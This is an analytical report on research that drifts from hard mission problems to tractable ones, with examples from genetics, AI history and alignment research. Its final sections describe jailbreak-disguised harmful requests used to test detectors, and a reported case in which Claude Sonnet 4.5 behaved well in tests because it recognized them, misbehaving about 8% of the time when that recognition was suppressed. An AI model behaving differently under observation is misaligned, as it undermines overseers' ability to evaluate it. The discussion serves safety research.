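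In practice, science seems to have only mild rivalry of this kind. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that got there first. Stronger rewards for being first could encourage exploration, but also hasty work. Hoelzemann and colleagues also cite research that links scientific races to lower quality.

### Tangier disease and Gardner syndrome

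People with Tangier disease, a rare inherited condition, have extremely low HDL cholesterol levels. A 1982 study found a moderate link between the disease and the gene APOA1. According to Hoelzemann and colleagues, this lead drew attention away from other candidates, and scientists did not identify the true cause, mutations in the ABCA1 gene, until 1999.

Gardner syndrome is an inherited condition in which polyps form in the colon. Early studies found only weak genetic links, so researchers looked more widely and identified the responsible gene, APC, in 1991. That was eight years before the breakthrough on Tangier disease, although a similar number of publications had covered each disease.

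Hoelzemann and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate their idea, and two diseases can differ in many ways besides their early leads. APOA1 also barely counts as a medium lead on their scale. They needed a much larger sample to know whether the pattern was general.

They used DisGeNET, a database that scores each gene-disease pair by the strength of the evidence linking them. Scores below the 60th percentile counted as low, those from the 60th to the 90th as medium, and those above the 90th as breakthroughs. They classified each disease by the highest-scoring gene studied for it by 2000, then followed the research until 2019.

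Among diseases without an early breakthrough, those with a medium lead were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and breakthroughs took an average of 1.7 years longer. Researchers also explored about 20% fewer new genes per paper.

### Sixteen points or ten

The study's abstract gives a larger effect on breakthroughs, 16 points, and its introduction gives a delay of 2.8 years. The introduction mentions 3,864 diseases, while the main analysis starts from 5,519. These differences apparently come from the minimum number of publications a disease needed to be included. The minimum is ten in the main sample, and the larger estimates match a check limited to diseases with more than 25.

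| Publications required | Diseases in the analysis | Change in the chance of a breakthrough | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | 5,641 | −4.3 points (could be chance) | 0.9 years |
| At least 10 (main analysis) | 4,760 | −10.5 points | 1.7 years |
| More than 15 | 4,149 | −12.1 points | 2.1 years |
| More than 25 | 3,355 | −16.2 points | 2.8 years |

The statistical comparison leaves out some diseases, so the main analysis covers 4,760 of the 5,519. That is 86%, and 3,355 is 87% of 3,864. The similar proportions suggest that 3,864 is the number of diseases with more than 25 publications, although Hoelzemann and colleagues do not say so.

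The 16-point figure is therefore the largest of four estimates. The effect shrinks to about 2 points, and could be due to chance, if a breakthrough has to score above the 95th percentile instead of the 90th or if the early period ends in 1995. The drop in exploration remains under both changes. Hoelzemann and colleagues also tracked diseases year by year and found that exploration of new genes fell by about 24% after the first medium lead, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

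It is less certain that the drop in exploration caused the missed breakthroughs. Some diseases with a medium lead may have had no breakthrough because they have no high-scoring gene to find, since many common diseases arise from small contributions by many genes. When Hoelzemann and colleagues looked only at diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the extra delay fell to about nine months and could be due to chance. This check may understate the harm because it excludes diseases that still had no breakthrough. They also found that exploration fell after a medium lead in diseases closely related to ones that had already had a breakthrough, where researchers had more reason to expect one.

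Another difficulty is that the scores reflect what scientists knew in 2020. A researcher in 1990 could not have known that a gene would end up with a medium score. Repeating the analysis with scores from 2015 gave a drop of only 4.9 points and a delay of 0.9 years, and even those scores came long after the early period.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested whether competition helped by comparing diseases that few research leaders had studied with diseases that many had studied. A medium lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 percentage points in the first group and 4.4 points in the second. But the second estimate has a standard error of 15 points, so the true effect could be just as large as in the first group. The estimated delays were nearly the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years. The laboratory game gives better evidence that rivalry encourages exploration.

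### Using mice to test for cause and effect

Diseases with early medium leads may differ from other diseases in ways that also affect breakthroughs. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, something that changes which leads researchers find early but does not otherwise affect later breakthroughs.

Hoelzemann and colleagues used the genes that people share with laboratory mice. These genes are cheaper to study because researchers can experiment on the mouse version. In the data, they appeared in the literature 2.6 years earlier than other human genes and were about 27% more likely to have been studied before 2000. For each disease, the team calculated the share of mouse-shared candidate genes with medium scores. If that share was high, researchers who started with mouse-shared genes were more likely to come across a medium lead. The share was 7 of 27 for Tangier disease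 and 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

The share predicted early medium leads well. Using it, they estimated that such a lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delayed one by almost 16 years. These figures are much larger than the others mainly because the comparison group is different. It combines diseases with only weak leads and diseases that had already had a breakthrough, and about 85% of the group had had one by 2000. The estimates therefore don't show how much worse a medium lead is than a weak one.

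The method also assumes that the mix of scores among mouse-shared genes affects breakthroughs only through the early leads. This is doubtful because if more of a disease's shared genes have medium scores, fewer can have low or high ones, so the disease may have fewer breakthroughs available. DisGeNET also gives a gene extra points when there is mouse evidence for it, so mouse research affects the scores themselves. The method supports the idea that convenience shapes which leads come first, but it provides only weak evidence of how much those leads reduce breakthroughs.

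### If the known project also pays in papers

Players in the game search for gems, and gems are all they earn. A ruby is worth less than a diamond, but it is still a gem, and nobody reports it as a diamond. The players' goal does not change. In the worked example, everyone would explore if the known project had a payoff of 5 instead of 6. When the software in Vienna showed players a diamond, almost all of them went straight to it.

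This is under-exploration rather than tractability substitution. The players respond to the value of the known project but ignore how much their exploring would help others. The pull condition is not met, because they would leave the known project if they learned it was worth little.

That changes if the known project brings a private reward that does not depend on its value to the mission. Suppose each player gets papers worth 8 per period for working on the known project and no papers for exploring. New evidence then shows that the project is worthless to the mission. A player who stays with the project still gets 8 per period. If she explores, she gives up 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 for a 20% chance of finding something worth 7 more, an expected gain of 1.4. All five players stay, and the mission's return falls from 12 per player to zero.

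Without the papers, the players would have left as soon as they saw the evidence, since even an untouched project is worth 3.6 on average. The papers make their choice insensitive to transfer, which is the pull condition. If their funder still counts the work as progress, this is tractability substitution. If the papers were worth 16 per period, the players would stay even after someone showed them a project worth 15, because the papers alone would be worth more to them.

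The two cases need different remedies. In the original example, a payment of just over 0.6 would persuade one player to explore, but if papers are worth 8, the payment would have to be just over 3. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that funders pay for broad maps of a field, as they did with the Human Genome Project, and sometimes delay the release of intermediate results. Both measures could help researchers who want the best project but have settled on a decent one. They would do much less for researchers who stay because of the papers, since a better map does not change what the papers are worth to them.

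Real researchers presumably respond to both kinds of reward. The gene data can't separate them, because a scientist who keeps publishing on a medium lead may believe in it, need the publications, or both.

### AI tools and topics rich in data

Private rewards and a narrower range of topics also appear together in research that uses artificial intelligence. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI methods and checked its results against experts' judgments. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

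Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner. The advantages in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had been in similar positions early in their careers. However, ambitious or well-connected scientists may still be more likely to take up new tools.

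To measure the range of topics, they used software that represents each paper as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They then measured how widely samples of papers spread across this space. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields.

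Papers that cited an AI paper were slightly more varied than those that cited other papers, so the narrowing did not come from individual AI papers leading to narrower follow-up work. But the papers that cited an AI paper cited one another 22% less often. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, in which people sometimes do overlapping work without engaging with one another. The availability of data appeared to be a major reason AI use was concentrated in some areas, while original impact and funding priority had almost no connection with it. They warned that working "under the lamp post" of data-rich subjects could draw science away from foundational questions that have little data.

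These findings fit the case in which the known project also produces papers. Data-rich topics are easier to study with AI, and scientists who use AI do better in their careers. But Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, and did not show that science as a whole now covers 4.63% less ground. The other 99% of papers may still cover the neglected topics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their evidence comes from older machine learning methods, and their results for the period since ChatGPT are preliminary.

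A narrower range of topics also doesn't mean that researchers have abandoned a mission. Most of these papers have no stated practical goal to judge them by, and in some fields the data-rich topics may matter most. AI can also make neglected topics easier to study. Hoelzemann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, including ones that few people have studied. A scientist interested in an obscure gene can now start with a predicted structure of its protein.

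## When choosing the tractable problem is right

When solving one problem makes another easier, as AlphaFold may do for neglected genes, moving to the easier problem may serve a mission better than persisting with the hard one. The case against such a move runs as follows:

1. The mission's value lies in solving the bottleneck problem.
2. Work on the adjacent problem adds little to that.
3. The same effort would have added more if people had spent it on the bottleneck problem.
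4. So the shift is a loss to the mission.

The argument depends mainly on the comparison in the third premise. Low transfer alone does not show a loss, because the same people might have achieved even less on the bottleneck problem. Motives are irrelevant to the argument, so a field can drift to an easier problem because it is easier to publish on and still end up working on what the mission needs.

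### Value short of a full solution

By definition, a mission cannot succeed while its bottleneck problem remains unsolved, but a lesser result may still be worth having. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued this about machine translation around 1960, having concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. Asia Times (2020) quotes his example, in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, and pictures a playpen. A program would need information about the usual sizes of boxes and pens, and countless other facts of that kind.

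Bar-Hillel complained that machine translation researchers had misled themselves and their sponsors into waiting for "the real thing" when they could have had a partly automated system based on well-understood principles. He saw the bottleneck very clearly and recommended the easier problem. A machine's rough draft saves a translator time even if full automation never comes.

This objection works only if the funder wants what the easier problem delivers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1980s that artificial intelligence had produced much of interest to computer science but nothing that shed real light on the mind. If he was right, the research was a good use of money for sponsors who wanted better computing but not for those who wanted to understand the mind. Likewise, a diabetes charity may decide to pay for glucose monitors, but it should not count them as progress toward a cure.

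### Easier problems that help with the hard one

Teachers of mathematics have long recommended leaving a hard problem for an easier one. *solve a simpler version of the problem* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, offers this as the most useful tip for anyone stuck on a problem in mathematics, coding or negotiation. The classic source is *How to Solve It* by the mathematician George Polya, who called the easier problem an auxiliary problem, one we consider "not for its own sake" but in the hope that it will help us solve the original.

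Solving an auxiliary problem can help even if the solution doesn't accurately describe the original problem. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, described an engineer analyzing a mechanical system. She first assumes that its parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. Her equations then show infinite resistance to disturbance at a certain frequency. She recognizes this absurd result as a sign that the real system has a resonance near that frequency, so she builds a second model with damping, studies it only near that frequency, and finds two finite resonances close together.

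So even if two problems have little in common, work on one may still help with the other, and the second premise needs its own evidence. Some defenses of alignment work on today's models use the same reasoning. But the engineer returned to the real system immediately and could see whether the detour had helped. A field may take decades to return to its original problem, and the people who took the detour may have retired by then.

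### Problems nobody knows how to attack

The third premise holds only if useful work on the bottleneck problem is possible. The biologist Peter Medawar thought scientists were right to avoid problems where it was not. According to a reader's review of *The Art of the Soluble* on LibraryThing, he was answering the writer Arthur Koestler, who had complained that scientists don't seem to tackle the big, hard questions. *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991) quotes Medawar's reply that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence, and that if politics is the art of the possible, research is "the art of the soluble." He accepted that some of the most important problems in biology were therefore not yet on the agenda of practical research.

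People who quote Medawar's phrase to defend easy work tend to leave out the sentence that follows from it, that "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." He was asking scientists to pick the most important of the soluble problems, whereas tractability substitution means picking the most soluble of the problems that sound important enough. He also told young scientists, as quoted by Farnam Street, that anyone who wants to make important discoveries must study important problems, because "piffling" problems yield piffling answers.

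The Bell Labs mathematician Richard Hamming went further than Medawar. He said that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although any of them would have brought a Nobel Prize and a fortune. He did not consider these problems important, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. His use of "important" combines what this report calls importance and tractability. That makes sense for a scientist choosing what to work on next year, but it would mean that a mission's bottleneck problem stopped being important whenever people ran out of ideas for solving it, even though the mission still depended on it.

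Hamming said that great scientists keep a number of important problems in mind and keep thinking about how to attack them. Someone in a mission has to do this, even though funders who renew grants based on results will tend to drop that person.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) offers support to both sides of this dispute. Kuhn compared the ordinary problems of science to puzzles, which have an assured solution and test the solver's skill. He wrote that a cure for cancer or a lasting peace is often not a puzzle, because it may have no solution. Trying to solve such a problem is like trying to complete a jigsaw with pieces drawn at random from two different boxes, which would not be a test of skill. Kuhn thought science seems to move so fast partly because scientists stick to problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving.

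But Kuhn also described how scientists come to regard some problems as hopeless. A paradigm, the body of exemplary work and shared methods that a field builds on, gives scientists the concepts and instruments they use to state problems. Kuhn wrote that it can "insulate the community" from socially important problems that those tools cannot express as puzzles. Researchers then pass over the bottleneck problem because their methods give them no way to write the grant proposal, not because they have examined it and found its chances poor. Their estimate of its tractability will be too low, and outsiders with other tools may give a better one.

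Experts can also be too pessimistic about problems they do know how to state. Kuhn recalls that eighteenth-century scientists kept failing to derive the observed motion of the moon from Newton's laws. Some suggested changing the law of gravity at small distances, which, as Kuhn put it, would have meant defining a new puzzle instead of solving the old one. In 1750 one of them found out how to apply the existing laws to the problem. This is one case, and a writer who favors persistence could no doubt collect many others while leaving out the people who persisted and failed.

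### A break-even rule

These objections pull in different directions, and some arithmetic shows how large each consideration has to be. Suppose a team has a chance p of solving the bottleneck problem and a chance q of solving the adjacent one. Let V be the value at stake in either case, and let t be the transfer. The team can expect to add pV to the mission by working on the bottleneck problem and qtV by working on the adjacent one. The adjacent problem is therefore the better choice when

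qt > p, or equivalently t > p/q.

If the adjacent problem has a 60% chance of being solved and the mission problem has a 2% chance, the adjacent problem is the better choice when more than about 3.3% (0.02/0.60) of its solution's value transfers to the mission. At 10% transfer, the mission's expected gain is three times that of a direct attempt. Showing that most of the work on an adjacent problem does not carry over is therefore not enough to show that choosing it was a mistake.

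The rule can also favor the less tractable problem. Suppose two of every 200 mouse cures worked fully in patients and the rest did nothing, so average transfer was 1%. A 60% chance of success in mice would then be worth as much as a 0.6% chance of solving the human problem directly. A team with a 2% chance of solving the human problem directly should work on that instead. This comparison counts only cures and leaves out what researchers have learned about the disease from mice.

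Schemes that rate problems only by importance and tractability leave out transfer, t, so they cannot settle such a choice. Including it does not make the choice easy, because p, the chance of solving the bottleneck problem, is usually a guess. If the true chance is 0.2%, transfer has to exceed 0.33%. If it is 10%, transfer has to exceed 17%. Few experts could say with any confidence whether 0.2% or 10% is closer for a problem that no one has solved.

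The rule also treats transfer as automatic, but a stepping stone helps only if somebody returns to the original problem. Suppose a team has time for two attempts. If it makes two direct attempts at the bottleneck problem, each with a 2% chance of success, its chance of solving it is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. If it first tries an easier version, with a 60% chance of success, and then returns, its chance is 0.6x + 0.4 × 0.02, where x is its chance on the bottleneck problem after solving the easier one. The detour is better if x is above about 5.3%, roughly 2.6 times the original 2%. If only half of such teams return, x has to be above about 12%.

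### What one more team adds

A funder usually decides where the next team should go rather than whether a whole field should exist. For that decision, the chances of success matter less than how much difference one more team would make.

Suppose the 60% chance on the adjacent problem is the combined chance of 36 teams working independently, each with a 2.5% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.975³⁶, or about 60%. A thirty-seventh team raises this by only about one percentage point, because it makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other 36 all fail. If nobody is working on the bottleneck problem, a first team with a 2% chance adds two points there. The adjacent problem would be the better choice for the next team only if transfer exceeded 2/1, or 200%. Since transfer cannot exceed 100%, that team should work on the bottleneck problem however well the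 adjacent work carries over.

The same calculation can favor the adjacent problem again if the next team has little to offer on the bottleneck. A team of mouse specialists might add only a tenth of a point there. If nobody has any idea how to begin, another team might add a hundredth of a point or less.

| The choice | Added chance on the adjacent problem | Added chance on the bottleneck problem | Transfer needed |
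|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 teams on the adjacent problem, against one on the bottleneck | 60 points | 2 points | More than 3.3% |
| A first team, with both problems untouched | 2.5 points | 2 points | More than 80% |
| One more team in a crowded field | 1 point | 2 points | More than 200%, which is impossible |
| One more team of specialists in the adjacent problem | 1 point | 0.1 points | More than 10% |
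| One more team when nobody has an attack on the bottleneck | 1 point | 0.01 points | More than 1% |

The figures in the table assume that teams work independently. On a crowded problem, teams may help one another by sharing methods, so an extra team would add more than the table shows. On a bottleneck problem, ten teams may all be stuck for the same reason, and an eleventh with the same training would add almost nothing. Still, two people can agree on every probability in the first row and disagree about the next grant, because one is asking whether the adjacent problem was worth taking up and the other is asking whether it needs more people.

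### A virus that anyone could count

Two research programs that both chose a much simplified version of their problem show how hard it is to estimate transfer in advance.

In the late 1930s Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, wanted to understand how genes copy themselves. He chose to study bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Within about half an hour of a phage entering a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases many new phages, which a researcher can count the next day by the clear spots they leave on a plate of bacteria. Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey took up the same work, and others soon joined them in what became known as the phage group. In 1944 its members agreed to concentrate on seven phages that all grow in one strain of bacterium, so that they could compare their results.

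Luria and Delbrück published one of the group's best-known experiments in 1943. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria from a few cells each, exposed them to a phage, and counted the survivors. If exposure itself made some bacteria resistant, every culture should have had about the same number of survivors. If resistance came from chance mutations before exposure, a culture with an early mutation would contain many resistant descendants. The numbers varied widely, so the mutations had come first. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase labeled the phages' protein with radioactive sulfur and their DNA with radioactive phosphorus. Most of the DNA entered the bacteria and most of the protein stayed outside, which suggested that genes are made of DNA.

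These results held far beyond phages. James Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick in 1953, had been Luria's student. Medawar thought that England had young scientists more brilliant than Watson then, but that Watson had "something important to be clever about," as quoted by Today in Science History.

Delbrück's choice was not a complete success. He had hoped that studying phages would reveal new laws of physics, and it did not. He and many of his colleagues were also slow to take an interest in phages that lie dormant inside bacteria, which did not fit their system. Oswald Avery's group, using a different bacterium and no phages, had already found strong evidence in 1944 that DNA carries heredity. The phage group was doing basic biology rather than mission research in the strict sense, but its work shows that findings from a drastically simplified system can transfer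 very well.

### Blocks on a table

Around 1970, MIT researchers funded by the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) were trying to build machines with general intelligence. They worked on "micro-worlds," small artificial domains in which a program needed to know very little. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, describes the best-known example, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which could obey commands in limited English about a simplified world of blocks. The researchers hoped to approach an understanding of the real world by making micro-worlds gradually more realistic and then combining them.

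That did not work. By the mid-1970s, researchers had to face the problem of common sense, the everyday knowledge that tells a reader what kind of pen a toy box fits into. They tried several ways of storing this knowledge, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought none succeeded, and Winograd lost faith in the approach. The brothers argued that a physicist can study an isolated system and later join it to others because the same laws govern the parts and the whole, but that the world of business or the theater makes sense only to someone who already shares a general human understanding of life. The blocks had none of that background, so in their view they were not a small piece of the everyday world, and adding more pieces like them would not produce it.

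*A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits Bar-Hillel with naming the "first-step fallacy", the mistake behind AI optimism in the 1960s. People commit it when they treat limited early success as evidence that they will eventually reach the goal. Dreyfus wrote that climbing a hill gives no assurance that one will reach the sky by continuing. In terms of the break-even rule, the mistake is to raise one's estimate of t because q turned out to be high.

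Dreyfus had critics too. Papert's 1968 MIT memo was titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. A reviewer of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books thought the field had already become more realistic. It had given up "frontal assaults" and was gradually accumulating know-how, which the reviewer considered better suited to the nature of intelligence.

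### What people could have seen in 1970

An observer could not have used early success to decide which program to back, since both had plenty of it. The researchers' intentions would not have helped either. Minsky and Papert presented the micro-world as a stepping stone and named what they had left out. They called it a "fairyland" in which almost every statement would be false of the real world, and they said that learning to use such models without being misled was a central problem of their field.

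The best clue is what each simplification left out. Delbrück wanted to explain how living things reproduce and pass on changes. Phages do both and little else, so studying them removed nearly everything except the hard part of his problem, whereas the blocks world removed the hard part itself. Minsky and Papert wrote in the same proposal that AI did well on "toy" problems, which involved little contact with the rest of reality, but that programs needing to understand space, time or people's desires hardly matched a small child. John McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, pointed out that he had proposed research on common sense in 1958 and had expected it to be hard. So people in the field had identified the bottleneck more than a decade before SHRDLU, and anyone could have asked whether the blocks world still contained it.

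This test is easier to apply now than it was then. In 1938 nobody knew what a gene was made of, and Delbrück could not be sure that a phage had genes like those of a fly. The test also works badly when a problem is hard because of its size. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that critics made the same complaint about perceptrons as about symbolic programs, that they solved easy problems and gave no reason to expect more. Yet today's language models come from neural-network research, and they have no trouble with Bar-Hillel's toy box. Dreyfus was right about micro-worlds, but his view in 2012 that there was no reason to think AI was making progress, or was even possible, now looks wrong. The first-step fallacy is a fallacy even when the next steps succeed, so a funder who recognizes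 it still does not know which first steps to support.

The micro-worlds also look more like a mistaken estimate of transfer than like tractability substitution. Dreyfus charged that programmers had retreated to them to avoid the problem of deciding which facts are relevant in a situation. If he was right about the motive, the case is closer to substitution. But Minsky and Papert had written about the problem, and their student Eugene Charniak was working on what a program would need to know to understand children's stories. They guessed that a powerful intelligence could manage with fewer than a million statements about the world, an estimate that later work could prove wrong. When the micro-worlds failed to combine, researchers responded to this evidence about transfer by working on common sense directly.

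Even when choosing the tractable problem is right, researchers can claim too much credit for solving it. Putnam recalled a symposium at which one of the most famous people in AI, trying to be modest, said that the field had not achieved so much but now had "machines that understand children's stories." A sponsor who heard that would have thought AI had nearly solved the problem of common sense.

Minsky and Papert readily saw the same drift in related research. They complained that dozens and perhaps hundreds of people were working on methods of deduction while the problem of knowledge was "almost universally shunned." Elsewhere they wrote that technical methods in AI tended to become detached from their original goals, with automatic theorem proving a likely example, but that such splits had often been productive.

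The more serious error may have been in how the field divided its people and money between approaches. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, by 1970 work on neural networks had shrunk to "a few lonely, underfunded efforts," while symbolic researchers controlled the money, the graduate programs and the journals. One reason was that symbolic programs had proved theorems and solved puzzles with relatively little effort, while perceptron researchers needed a great deal of mathematics to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. In an influential critique of single-layer networks, Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be "sterile," but called it an important research problem to find out. Very few people took it up. Computers were far too slow for the networks that later succeeded, so a large research program might have achieved little. But most of the field's people already worked on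 the symbolic approach, and a handful of them would have been enough to keep research on multilayer networks going.

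## The dispute over alignment research

Critics say AI alignment research has the same imbalance that AI research had in 1970, with most people working where results come easily and very few working on what the mission depends on. This claim is hard to assess because the critics and the researchers they criticize disagree about what the mission depends on.

### What the critics take the bottleneck to be

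In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth takes it as given that most of the field works on easy problems instead of bottlenecks. He explains that answering every researcher's defense of their own work would take hundreds of pages, and he refers doubters to a series of his own posts and to one by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Wentworth's main example of a bottleneck in the essay is how to oversee an AI system without trusting its sensors, the question that the newcomer Carol turned away from. He doesn't present it as the only bottleneck. In the discussion that followed, he proposed a broader test of transfer, which is whether a piece of work will still be relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem and much else has changed. He thought most work on today's models would fail.

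In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), Soares describes a "sharp left turn," a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but whatever made it behave well does not. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having children, yet people invented birth control. He thinks solving this problem is necessary but not sufficient for alignment.

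Soares then went through more than ten plans and asked whether each would help with the sharp left turn. One was to train one AI system to report what another knows, so that people would learn of any deception early. Soares objected that the reporting system might stop understanding the other just when it mattered. He compared this to scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution. The scans might decode vision very well for a long time, then fail when one species took up abstract mathematics. Eric Drexler's plan was to divide AI into narrow services that are not dangerous on their own. Soares saw this as a way around the problem and was glad some people were trying it, but he did not count it as an attempt at a solution.

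Most of these discussions are dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and Soares warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans in important ways. His main complaint was about the field's overall mix of research. He predicted "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard. If 200 people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated attempts at the problem, he would start to think the odds were favorable, even if he expected any given attempt to fail.

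Wentworth and Soares differ slightly on what counts as working on the hard problem. Wentworth cites the graduate who spent months on latent knowledge as someone who took on a hard problem, whereas Soares thought the plan he had heard for that problem assumed away the hard part. Both could be right, since a plan for working on a hard problem need not be hard itself. But a funder who used Wentworth's essay to choose projects might fund some that Soares would say miss the central difficulty.

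### Streetlighting or good priorities

A commenter on Wentworth's essay replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible way to prioritize problems by tractability. Theorists have published different lists of the hard problems in alignment, so most of them must be wrong about at least some of it. A researcher who sticks with one theorist's bottleneck may therefore spend years on something irrelevant. The commenter thought such stubbornness had harmed the field about as much as streetlighting had. Their example was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which they guessed had once taken up about 30% of researchers' time. MIRI, though known for insisting on the hard problems, may have favored decision theory partly because it was tractable enough that the institute could hire people to work on it.

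The commenter also argued that people can solve hard problems only by turning them into smaller, well-defined ones. "We have no idea what is going on inside these networks" doesn't give researchers a specific task, but they can start work on a method for editing a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In this view, two of Carol's rationalizations, adding an assumption and trying an easier version first, are ordinary problem-solving of the kind Polya taught.

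The commenter accepted part of the charge, agreeing that publication incentives distort a lot of alignment research and that somebody eventually has to solve the hard version. The commenter wrote that prioritizing by tractability was a problem only to the extent that researchers could not also prioritize by relevance. That is nearly the pull condition, so the two sides agree about what would be wrong but disagree about how often it happens.

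The researcher Leo Gao also replied that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted this but said his complaint was that the ideas that spread most successfully in alignment are among the poor ones. The reply was that AI research itself had succeeded even though its most popular ideas were often not its best. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and an important paper on how models improve with scale went almost unnoticed when it appeared.

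Wentworth was then asked about four lines of research, including the science of how neural networks generalize and methods for supervising systems that people cannot easily check. He called all four basically useless for aligning AI much more capable than people, even indirectly, at least in any version he had seen pursued. He later made an exception for one approach to generalization. If transfer is that close to zero, the break-even rule gives almost no reason to work on them. But other readers had to ask him for his reasons, and one doubted that anyone could hand alignment research over to AI systems without some method of supervising them.

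LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, holds a yearly review in which users reassess older posts. In the review of posts from 2024, one reviewer gave *The Field of AI Alignment* −4 points. The reviewer agreed that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy, but said that 80% of the post read like a complaint that other researchers don't share Wentworth's taste for physics-style approaches. Wentworth blames the shortage of good work partly on recruits without enough technical training, but the reviewer said he was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers. A second reviewer disliked the psychological speculation and found the proposal to recruit smarter people uninteresting.

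A third reviewer gave the essay +4 but questioned whether alignment should be a field aimed at solving one big problem. The reviewer wanted it to aim for deep scientific understanding instead, and thought researchers with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity. If alignment were that kind of field, it would not be mission research, so tractability substitution could not occur in it. But most people who fund alignment research presumably do so because they want AI systems to be safe.

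The complaint about taste may well be fair, but a physicist can prefer physics-style research and still be right that other work won't transfer.

### Dictionaries for a model's thoughts

Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internals, is a good test case because both critics largely exempt it from their charge. Soares endorsed it but thought its researchers' targets were too modest to help with the sharp left turn. Wentworth said the field might be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as there seems to be. So if interpretability researchers have moved to easier problems, they have left work that both critics valued.

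Until recently, much of their effort went into sparse autoencoders. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and nearly all of the weights f are zero. Researchers hoped each pattern would match a concept that people could recognize. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the dictionary with, so researchers usually scored an autoencoder by how closely it rebuilt x with a given number of patterns.

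In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, reported a test of whether the dictionaries were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests were disguised by "jailbreaks," prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with disguises that were not in the training examples. They expected a detector built from a few recognizable concepts to work better on new disguises than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activations.

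The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A detector that used a single dictionary pattern could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 patterns fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new disguises. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The dictionaries did help the team notice accidental differences between its datasets, such as requests that ended in brackets.

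They changed their minds partly because other groups were getting similar results; one failed test would not have been enough. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting problems in datasets. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warned that how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations may be a poor predictor of its success on the tasks people care about. Later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known.

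Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They did not call the tools useless, and they could not tell which flaws were fundamental and which were fixable.

### From understanding to proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change in its research. It had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would now begin each focused project with a "North Star," an intermediate goal on the way to safe AI, and measure progress on a proxy task that researchers can try on today's models.

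Its main example came from the AI company Anthropic. In the company's alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers adjusted its activations to suppress this recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They found the adjustment by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The North Star here is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best available stand-ins for those models.

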